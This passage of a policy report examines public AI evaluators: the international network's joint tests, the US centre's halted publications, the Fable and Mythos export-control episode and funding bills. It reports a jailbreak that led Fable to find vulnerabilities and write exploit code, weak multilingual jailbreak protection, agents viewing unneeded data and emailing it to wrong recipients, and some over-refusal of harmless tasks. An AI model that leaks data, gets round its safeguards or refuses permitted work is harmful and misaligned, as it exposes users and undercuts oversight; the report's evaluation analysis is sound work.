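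Developers may also pay less attention to harm that nobody intends. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint study by the Singaporean and Korean institutes in which no one attacked the agents. Three agents attempted 12 ordinary tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, with access to realistic files, databases and email. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished the task but looked at data they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people.

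The two institutes scored each task with 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software). They left a safety criterion out of the score if the agent never reached the relevant step. An agent that broke down after passing two of ten safety criteria would score 100%, so Baek and colleagues also tracked how many criteria went untested.

This work is useful to a company that is about to give an agent access to its email, but a government can't use it to find out whether the same model would help someone make a virus. Singapore therefore still depends on other evaluators to test for the most dangerous capabilities.

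In June 2026, Singapore and Microsoft agreed to work together on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, Anthropic promised technical exchanges with Singapore's government to evaluate Anthropic's models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*). These exchanges could give Singapore much less than the early access that the British and American bodies have had.

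The agreement with Anthropic also raises a question of independence. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026, so the state has a large financial stake in it. Nothing suggests that GIC influences the institute, but one argument for public evaluators is that they have no financial stake in the results.

### Three exercises in eight months

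The network published joint exercises from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The last two each had two strands.

| Exercise | Led by | Source of the tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | US, UK and Singapore | Three benchmarks | The three leaders |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, with Japan | Existing datasets, translated by members | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
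| February 2025, cyber | UK | Benchmarks including an internal French one | UK |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore | Seven public datasets and ten new Kenyan tasks | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| July 2025, cyber | UK | Two public benchmarks | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

The pilot tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The US centre ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

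In February 2025 the members looked at safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore put up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score.

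Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili for at least one model. A developer that tested only in English would have missed this problem. But on privacy, answers in English scored lower than those in other languages, by up to 14 points compared with the best of them, so a developer could not assume that English was always safest.

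Vij and colleagues concede that developers may already know about some of these weaknesses. They also don't say which model got which scores, so a company choosing between the two can't use the results.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, in the strand on fraud and data leaks, the larger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages and the smaller one about 23%. Not all of the failures were harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

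The differences between languages are uncertain too. The larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of 156 results were independent, the 95% margin of error on this 9.7-point gap would be about 11 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The margin is probably smaller because the tasks were translations of one another, but each agent attempted each task only once per language.

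On data leaks, the smaller agent seemed 8 points safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's analysts attributed such results to incompetence, because in Farsi the agents often failed to carry out harmful instructions that they could follow in English. The analysts expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A government that read the higher score as evidence of good safeguards would be mistaken.

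The cyber strand was mainly about how to run a test. Two open models attempted 119 hacking challenges, usually ten times each. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, and the gains for both models had already become small before one million. The UK institute's later tests showed that this figure is out of date for newer models, but Seah and colleagues' recommendation to find the right limit with a comparable model is still sound.

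The cyber strand also found faults in the tests themselves. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other model's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. When one institute finds such a fault in a public benchmark, every other user can correct it.

### Where the automated judge was wrong

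A language model can score thousands of answers for much less money than human reviewers. The exercises compared these automated judges with people who knew the languages. In February 2025, the judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% or less.

Errors of this size can hide the effect that the test is meant to measure. The Japanese disagreement rate was larger than the gap of 10 to 15 points between the weakest languages and English, so an institute that relied only on the judge could have got the size or even the direction of a language gap wrong.

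The judge often accepted an answer because it began with a warning. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether a DNA test would work on it. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what kind of hair the test needed. The judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

Agents were harder to judge. In July 2025, one automated judge disagreed with people 15% to 36% of the time, and the other 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. Both judges were usually too lenient, although they were stricter than people in Mandarin. Automated judging is therefore least reliable in some of the languages where an institute would most like to save on reviewers.

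Human reviewers from different countries don't always provide a consistent standard either. Canada's reviewers judged Cantonese answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was lawful there and the prompt could not test this.

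### Designing a test and controlling it

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises. It separates authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing, data, funding and model access the test needs. It divides design into writing the tasks and setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it.

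In the July 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote ten tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, and built the tools for them. Singapore ran the tasks on its platform, and the scoring followed a framework whose development Singapore had led. The exercise therefore covered risks that mattered to Kenyans, but Kenya did not decide alone what an agent had to do to pass.

The table groups members by the totals in Adan and colleagues. Singapore and the UK have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight members each have a recorded role in two. The last column counts the exercises in which an institute led a strand or added something new, such as tasks, measures or its own variations.

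| Members | Exercises led | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises led or given new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the UK | All three | All three | All three |
| Japan and the US | One | One | One |
| Australia | None | Two | Two |
| France | None | One | Two |
| South Korea | None | One | One |
| EU AI Office | None | One | None |
| Kenya | None | None | One |
| Canada | None | None | None |

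The leading institutes also ran the models in every exercise. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running any. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain the division. In July 2025, the EU AI Office did the opposite of Kenya and ran cyber tests that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes it as one of three members that ran them.

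Sources disagree about whether Japan led the July exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore, but Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor that did not run models. If the Australian account is right, Japan is an exception to the finding about leaders. However, the exercise's own report supports Adan and colleagues' account, since it names only Singapore and Britain as leaders of its two strands.

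A more important limit, which Adan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the documents don't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada may have preferred to contribute linguists and leave the computing to others. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so an institute with no recorded model runs may still have run some.

Computing costs probably don't explain the division. On the earlier assumptions, running both agents on all 156 tasks in one language would cost about $570. Singapore has published the February datasets with Moonshot, and both models tested in that exercise are open-weight. Kenya could therefore probably repeat the Kiswahili test if it had the engineers. The July fraud test would be harder to repeat because the larger agent was a closed model, and its provider could withdraw access.

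Adan and colleagues also observe that automated scoring of agents was worst in the languages of people with the least control over the tests. Kiswahili fits this pattern, and Telugu and Hindi had no Indian institute behind them. But in February 2025 the automated judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that strand and ran its own tests. Control over a test therefore doesn't guarantee good scoring. Adan and colleagues accept that the records can't show that a lack of control caused the errors.

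### Does pooling multiply small budgets?

By pooling their work, ten institutes can build a test once instead of ten times. Members shared a lot of work in the exercises. In July 2025 they divided up the cyber analysis, used statistical software from the UK institute, and ran the US centre's version of a hacking benchmark, even though the centre didn't take part. Free software such as Moonshot and Inspect also lets institutes benefit from each other's work without meeting.

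Joint exercises do need meetings, and the saving depends on what the members would otherwise have done. Suppose the common part of a test, such as the English tasks and the scoring guide, costs F to build. If *n* institutes take part, each spends *k* on coordination, and *m* of them would otherwise have built the test alone, then pooling saves

*m*F − (F + *nk*).

Nine institutes took part in July 2025. If building the test costs $125,000, or half a year's work by one specialist, and all nine would have built it anyway, pooling saves money as long as coordination costs each institute less than about $111,000. If only two would have built it, the limit falls to about $13,900 each, or less than three weeks of one specialist's time. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors, nearly eight per institute, so in the second case two days of coordination per person would use up the whole saving.

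The second case seems more likely, since nothing suggests that most members were planning such a test on their own. Coordination also took effort, because the members had to agree on whether sending personal data to a doctor was harmful and on which parts of a program to translate. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and the agent would get a bad score because of the translator's mistake.

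Sharing the work does more to widen a test than to save money. Singapore could have tested English and Mandarin on its own, but it would have had to find and check reviewers for Farsi, Kiswahili and Korean. With the other members' help, it could compare nine or ten languages by roughly the same method, which no institute seems to have done by itself.

Saving money by sharing tests also conflicts with independence. The exercises were efficient because one institute ran most of the tests, but Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. The extra computing would cost little, but each institute would need engineers to run the tests, and small institutes have few to spare. Repeating a test is still worthwhile when the result matters. The Singaporean and Korean institutes built separate test environments for the same scenarios to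 see whether the environment affected the findings.

Institutes would probably find it hardest to pool tests of the most dangerous capabilities. Nearly all the models in the main tests were open-weight. But a joint test of an unreleased model would need an agreement about who could see the model and the results, and a developer or its government might object to some members. A small institute without early access could write tasks for institutes that have it, but might never see how the model performed.

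The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Adan and colleagues, who counted its joint exercises up to October 2026, found none published after July 2025. Recent joint tests have involved pairs of institutes, such as the Singaporean and Korean study of data leaks and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. Two institutes have less to negotiate than nine, which may help explain why the Kimi K3 assessment came out so quickly. But the other members had no part in designing these tests and can use only what the pairs publish.

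## Whether findings reach the public and the people who decide

A finding is useful only if someone acts on it. The developer can fix the fault, the government can restrict the model, or the public can take precautions. Money helps an evaluator find problems, but it helps much less in getting the findings to these people.

Apart from money, getting a flaw repaired requires less than other uses of the findings. The evaluator has to show the developer's engineers an attack they can reproduce, and the two sides have to trust each other with confidential details. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent, although no official had ordered it to. Ideally the evaluator also tests the repair, but the UK institute could not test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

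To restrict a model, a government official needs the legal power to do so and some idea of which results would justify using it. The evaluator also has to get its findings to that official before the decision. To inform the public, the evaluator needs permission to publish and must give enough detail for outsiders to check the result. Informing the public can conflict with informing officials. A developer that expects bad publicity may share less with the evaluator, and an official who wants to keep a model's abilities secret may block a report that would have warned a hospital to update its software.

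### The order to stop publishing

The US centre was already testing unreleased models when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order lets companies volunteer their most capable models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

In May, while officials were preparing the order, the White House told the centre to take down its announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By the week after the order was signed, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the order. The centre continued to test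 models for the government.

Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. OpenAI sided with the centre and discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, would slow the release of new models.

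Security is a reasonable argument for the halt, since a public report on a model's hacking skills may show criminals which model to misuse. But the argument is weak for the reports the centre had published by then, which compared Chinese models that anyone could download with American models that were mostly already on sale.

The halt was partial. The centre's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, and in November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on the centre's draft guidance. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Guidance can help other evaluators design tests, but it cannot replace results on particular models.

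Both July reports found that the Chinese models trailed the best American ones. If officials approve only results they like, reports on faults in American models would never appear, and the public could be misled even if every published figure were accurate. Nothing shows that officials have chosen reports this way, but the pattern is a reason for caution.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cyber work. The centre seems to have tested the model in the days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do, according to Transformer.

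On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

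Anthropic then tested weaker models. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Amazon is not neutral either, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells its own models. A public evaluator would have been the natural body to settle the dispute.

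There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft has four criteria, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to Amazon's report, as far as the public accounts allow.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Hardly at all, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
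| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | Few, as far as is known: it found several flaws and produced one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain the technique? | Perhaps easily, since Amazon had it within three days of the release, unless it had access earlier |

An official who worried most about how easily others could find the technique might have blocked Fable, while one who gave priority to capability gain would probably have allowed it. More testing would not settle their disagreement about which criterion should count most.

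On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, presumably because officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, to report malicious activity and to work with the government on the release of future models. These terms come from a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026).

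### The centre's small part in the decision

The centre seems to have contributed more to lifting the controls than to imposing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The centre stress-tested the new safeguards, according to CyberScoop, and had also tested the old ones.

The public knows the centre's conclusion only from Anthropic, the company it was testing. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers agreed both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but did not say how many attacks the researchers tried or how many succeeded. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, their findings made the original controls harder to justify. An official who disagreed with Anthropic's summary would have had no published report to cite.

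People outside the centre made the main decisions. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who gave input on the response. The list includes Cairncross, Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but nobody from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to reopen access.

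The centre also had little part in the decision on GPT-5.6. The White House asked OpenAI to limit that model's release to a few approved partners, and OpenAI replied that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". A lack of money cannot explain why the centre had so little influence in either case. The centre had tested Anthropic's model, and it belongs to the department that imposed the controls.

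The dispute did bring offers of more help with testing. Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power. The centre could benefit a great deal from this, but the government could designate other agencies instead.

### A testing framework that stayed secret

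The June order also required the administration to write a framework for these voluntary tests by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials met the deadline, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and said that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

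Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for its policy on limiting access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their argument that an "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. A company that builds its products on an American model could lose access overnight, as Fable's customers did in June, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the company has already downloaded. The Associated Press reported that Congress also began asking that month why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

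The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the US government's AI evaluation framework. The government first released 132 pages of records with almost everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

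The government has good reason to keep parts of such a framework secret, because a developer that knew the exact score that triggers a restriction might tune its model to score just below it. But the government could explain who makes the decision, how long the developer has to wait and how it can appeal. The senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which would be a suitable compromise. Without an outline of the process, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have to consider the centre's findings.

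A congressional committee may soon be able to demand the centre's unpublished assessments and question the officials who stopped their release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration. A new cross-party group of House members also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. It intends to draw on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services, so it may become another audience for the centre's findings.

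### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. CNA reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the move would have formalised an existing arrangement. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

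Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence. They told Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, is concerned that treating model safety as a national security matter gives officials more room for secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

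Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this view some support, because a body is more likely to be heard if its leader attends the discussions than if its leader holds technical meetings afterwards. The evidence on funding is weaker, because the administration had already asked Congress for $27 million before it planned the move.

Both predictions could come true, since the centre might have more influence on officials while telling the public less. Cairncross, one of the two people who were to supervise the transferred staff, had also helped stop the centre's publications. He has since left his post, and his successor could reverse that decision. Publishing a finding that embarrasses an American company or the White House would be a good test of the centre's independence. It came close to this in May, when it reported that DeepSeek V4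 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on most tests.

Under their accord with the White House, the companies will hire external auditors by the end of December and aim to have an independent committee of the board meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA. Auditors' findings could therefore reach a company's directors but not the centre. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

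### British influence without legal power

The UK institute cannot force anyone to act on its findings either, but it has better access to the people who can. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the parent body of the NCSC. Transformer concluded that the institute appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, and that it feeds its work into the rules regulators apply and works with the NCSC.

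These links cost almost nothing, though a larger staff can more easily spare people to brief ministers and other agencies. An evaluator can also be close to the head of government and still publish. The institute released its results on GPT-6.2 Astra even though they showed how little it cost to break into a simulated company network. The NCSC could then explain to businesses what the results meant for their defences.

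The institute's findings led both OpenAI and Anthropic to change safeguards that its testers had helped defeat. But there is no published case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what the institute found.

Government decisions that the institute's work changed are harder to find. On 1 December, the day the institute published its Astra results, the prime minister's office called on AI companies to be more transparent. Ministers had probably seen the results by then, but the timing alone does not show that the results prompted the appeal, which placed no obligation on the companies. The institute's advice may have influenced decisions made in private, especially on cyber defence, but outsiders cannot tell whether ministers acted on the advice or already intended to do what it recommended.

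Personal links are also less durable than legal powers. A new prime minister could choose another adviser, and the institute would keep its laboratory but lose some of its influence. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, the institute could not obtain the model for testing, despite its direct access to the prime minister.

### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents, evaluate a model, and demand access to it, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model.

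The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, many times the yearly budget of any public evaluator. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access for an evaluation, so a tester that a provider finds difficult has much less reason to fear losing access.

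It is unclear how much the office has used these powers in their first four months. It took part in the international network's cyber tests in 2025, before it had them. Because it has only just gained the power to fine companies, it may reasonably begin by asking for documents and repairs, and a company may change its model privately to avoid a formal case. The powers could therefore have had an effect even if the public record is short.

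The size of the office's staff limits how much it can check for itself. Suppose a proper evaluation takes five testers 20 working days for each kind of risk, and the office covers the four main risks in the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Each model would then take 400 days of testers' time. If each tester works 220 days a year, the office would need about 55 testers to evaluate 30 models a year, and about nine to evaluate five.

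The office could probably manage the smaller programme but not the larger one, because many of its roughly 125 staff are not testers. It can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which helps with temporary shortages, but it would still need enough skilled staff to judge their work.

For the rest, the office has to rely largely on evidence from the companies. The AI Act encourages this, because the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance only when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate wider risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Requesting documents first saves money and spares developers unnecessary tests, but a company chooses which experiments to run before anyone asks for the results. Although a lawyer can spot a missing document, the office needs someone who has run similar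 experiments to notice when one used too few tokens.

### Does authority matter more than budget?

Transformer argues that the US centre might lack the authority to do its job even if it had as much money as the UK institute. The events of June support this. A larger budget could have paid for more tests of Fable, but it would not have required Lutnick or Bessent to read the results before acting. Legal authority matters most when a developer stands to lose money, for example when an evaluator wants to delay a launch.

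The argument is weaker for repairs. Neither the British nor the American body could order a company to fix anything, yet both found flaws that companies fixed quickly. Authority would have given them longer access to the models and perhaps a right to test the final repair, but they would still have needed skilled people to find the flaws. A budget helps to hire and keep those people.

The export controls also show the danger of using authority without enough technical evidence. The government took two products away from all their users after a report from one company, and the most detailed public check of that report came from another company, whose products were at stake. Officials may have had secret evidence that justified the decision. If they did not, they could have learned much of what they needed to know from a comparison with older models. At a generous $10 an attempt, ten attempts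 on each of eight models would have cost $800. The centre could easily have afforded this and may have done it, but officials did not have to wait for the results before deciding.

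## Proposals for getting more from public evaluation

The most popular proposal in Washington for improving government testing is to give the US centre more money. Other proposals would have public bodies test fewer things, put private auditors under public supervision, or make developers pay. These ideas can be combined, as in a draft federal bill that pairs a much larger budget with a scheme for licensing auditors.

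### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text it considered, authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

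An authorisation sets up a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it, while an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. The US centre has been funded through appropriations without an authorising law of its own. H.R. 9363 would not itself increase the centre's budget, and appropriators could still give it $10 million or nothing. A more modest rival bill from Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027 only.

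The $20 million is the most the bill could authorise, not an estimate of what the centre needs. According to Transformer, a House rule limits such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. In July he told a hearing that it would be closer to $100 million, and FedScoop noted that the Science Committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have backed his amendment.

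Supporters expect little from the $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would let the centre do roughly what it does now, somewhat better and more often. Obernolte wants $100 million, arguing that the bill gives the centre too many duties for $20 million. The committee then added more duties, including setting standards for AI agents and monitoring AI systems that do AI research, but no more money.

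The earlier budget example gives a rough idea of what each sum could buy. At $250,000 per employee, a $20 million centre could employ 50 people and have $7.5 million left. That would cover cyber tests with ten times as many tokens at the optimistic price ($3.6 million) but not at the cautious one ($14.4 million). With $100 million, the centre could employ 150 people, pay for the same cyber tests at the cautious price, and run four laboratory trials a year with about 600 novices in each. It would have about $29 million left for new tasks and everything else. Its budget would be about a quarter larger than the UK institute's.

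Hiring 150 people would be difficult, because only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models. If the centre recruited quickly, it would take many of them from METR, Apollo Research or the UK institute, and the world would gain less testing than one would expect from the budget. H.R. 9363 lets the centre hire 15 experts outside the usual federal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have lifted this cap. It would be sensible to raise the budget over several years and spend much of the early money on things other than permanent staff, such as human trials, computing and tasks built by outside experts.

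Another part of the bill might give the centre more say in decisions like the June suspension of Fable and Mythos. It would require the White House to include the centre's director in any AI policy process that involves several agencies, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Cabinet members would hear from the director but could still ignore the advice.

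The bill does less for the public. The director may publish evaluations but does not have to. Information that a developer supplies stays confidential unless the developer agrees to release it, and no government may use it to regulate that developer's related activities. These protections would encourage companies to share more. They could also let a company block the release of important details, though arguably not scores that the centre measured itself.

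H.R. 9363 seems to have stalled. The American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote in June as the latest action. Senate appropriators were still working from a committee draft on 12 November, so the money was not settled either. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), that House Republicans hoped to pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

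That sum matches the one in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would also override some state AI laws. Transformer reported that most Democrats thought the override too broad. The larger budget is tied to a dispute that has little to do with testing. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

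### Testing only what others cannot

A public body could also get more from its existing budget by testing fewer things. It would keep the work that requires classified knowledge, such as testing whether a model could improve a secret weapon design, and the work that requires neutrality, such as comparing rival companies' models. Developers and private testers would do the rest.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued for the classified part in November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, written with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious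 cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This sort of specialisation could leave the US centre with less to do.

Neutrality is a better argument for the centre. For example, the centre could have settled the dispute between Amazon and Anthropic over the Fable jailbreak without needing secret information or much money.

Specialising costs almost nothing and mainly saves staff. In the earlier example, the centre needed 15 specialists, three in each of five fields. If it left two fields to others, it would need nine, and the remaining six people could test more models or test them for longer. It would save less on computing, because the shorter agent tests, which are the easiest to hand over, cost only about $320,000 a year in the example.

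The obvious worry is that developers would then mark their own work in the fields the government had left. Spot checks would help. Suppose a developer reports 50 results, of which five are seriously wrong, and the public evaluator repeats ten chosen at random. The chance that it repeats at least one of the wrong ones is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%.

If it repeats 20, the chance rises to about 93%. This works only if the developer can't predict which results the evaluator will choose and must supply the same version of the model. It also doesn't address tests the developer never ran.

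Specialisation could also widen an existing gap in testing AI systems where they are used. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* criticises plans for independent testing for already concentrating on catastrophic risks and frontier developers. It cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. A hospital or an employer needs to know how a system behaves in its own setting, and it can't learn that from an NSA review of cyber weapons. Singapore's institute does some of this work, but private evaluators would have to do most of it.

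### Private auditors under public supervision

An independent verification organisation would be a private body that audits AI developers under government licence and oversight. The public body would supervise a handful of auditors instead of testing every model itself. Brundage and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, partly because it would not rely entirely on governments' expertise and speed. They want a nonprofit supervisor that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards.

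Several American states have already legislated. The table is based on a survey in *Key Institutional Considerations* of the position in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo an audit | Who approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody, but auditors must register by 2029 |
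| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No body named |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Nobody; companies can volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five auditors |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, twice a year | The US centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Commerce Department |

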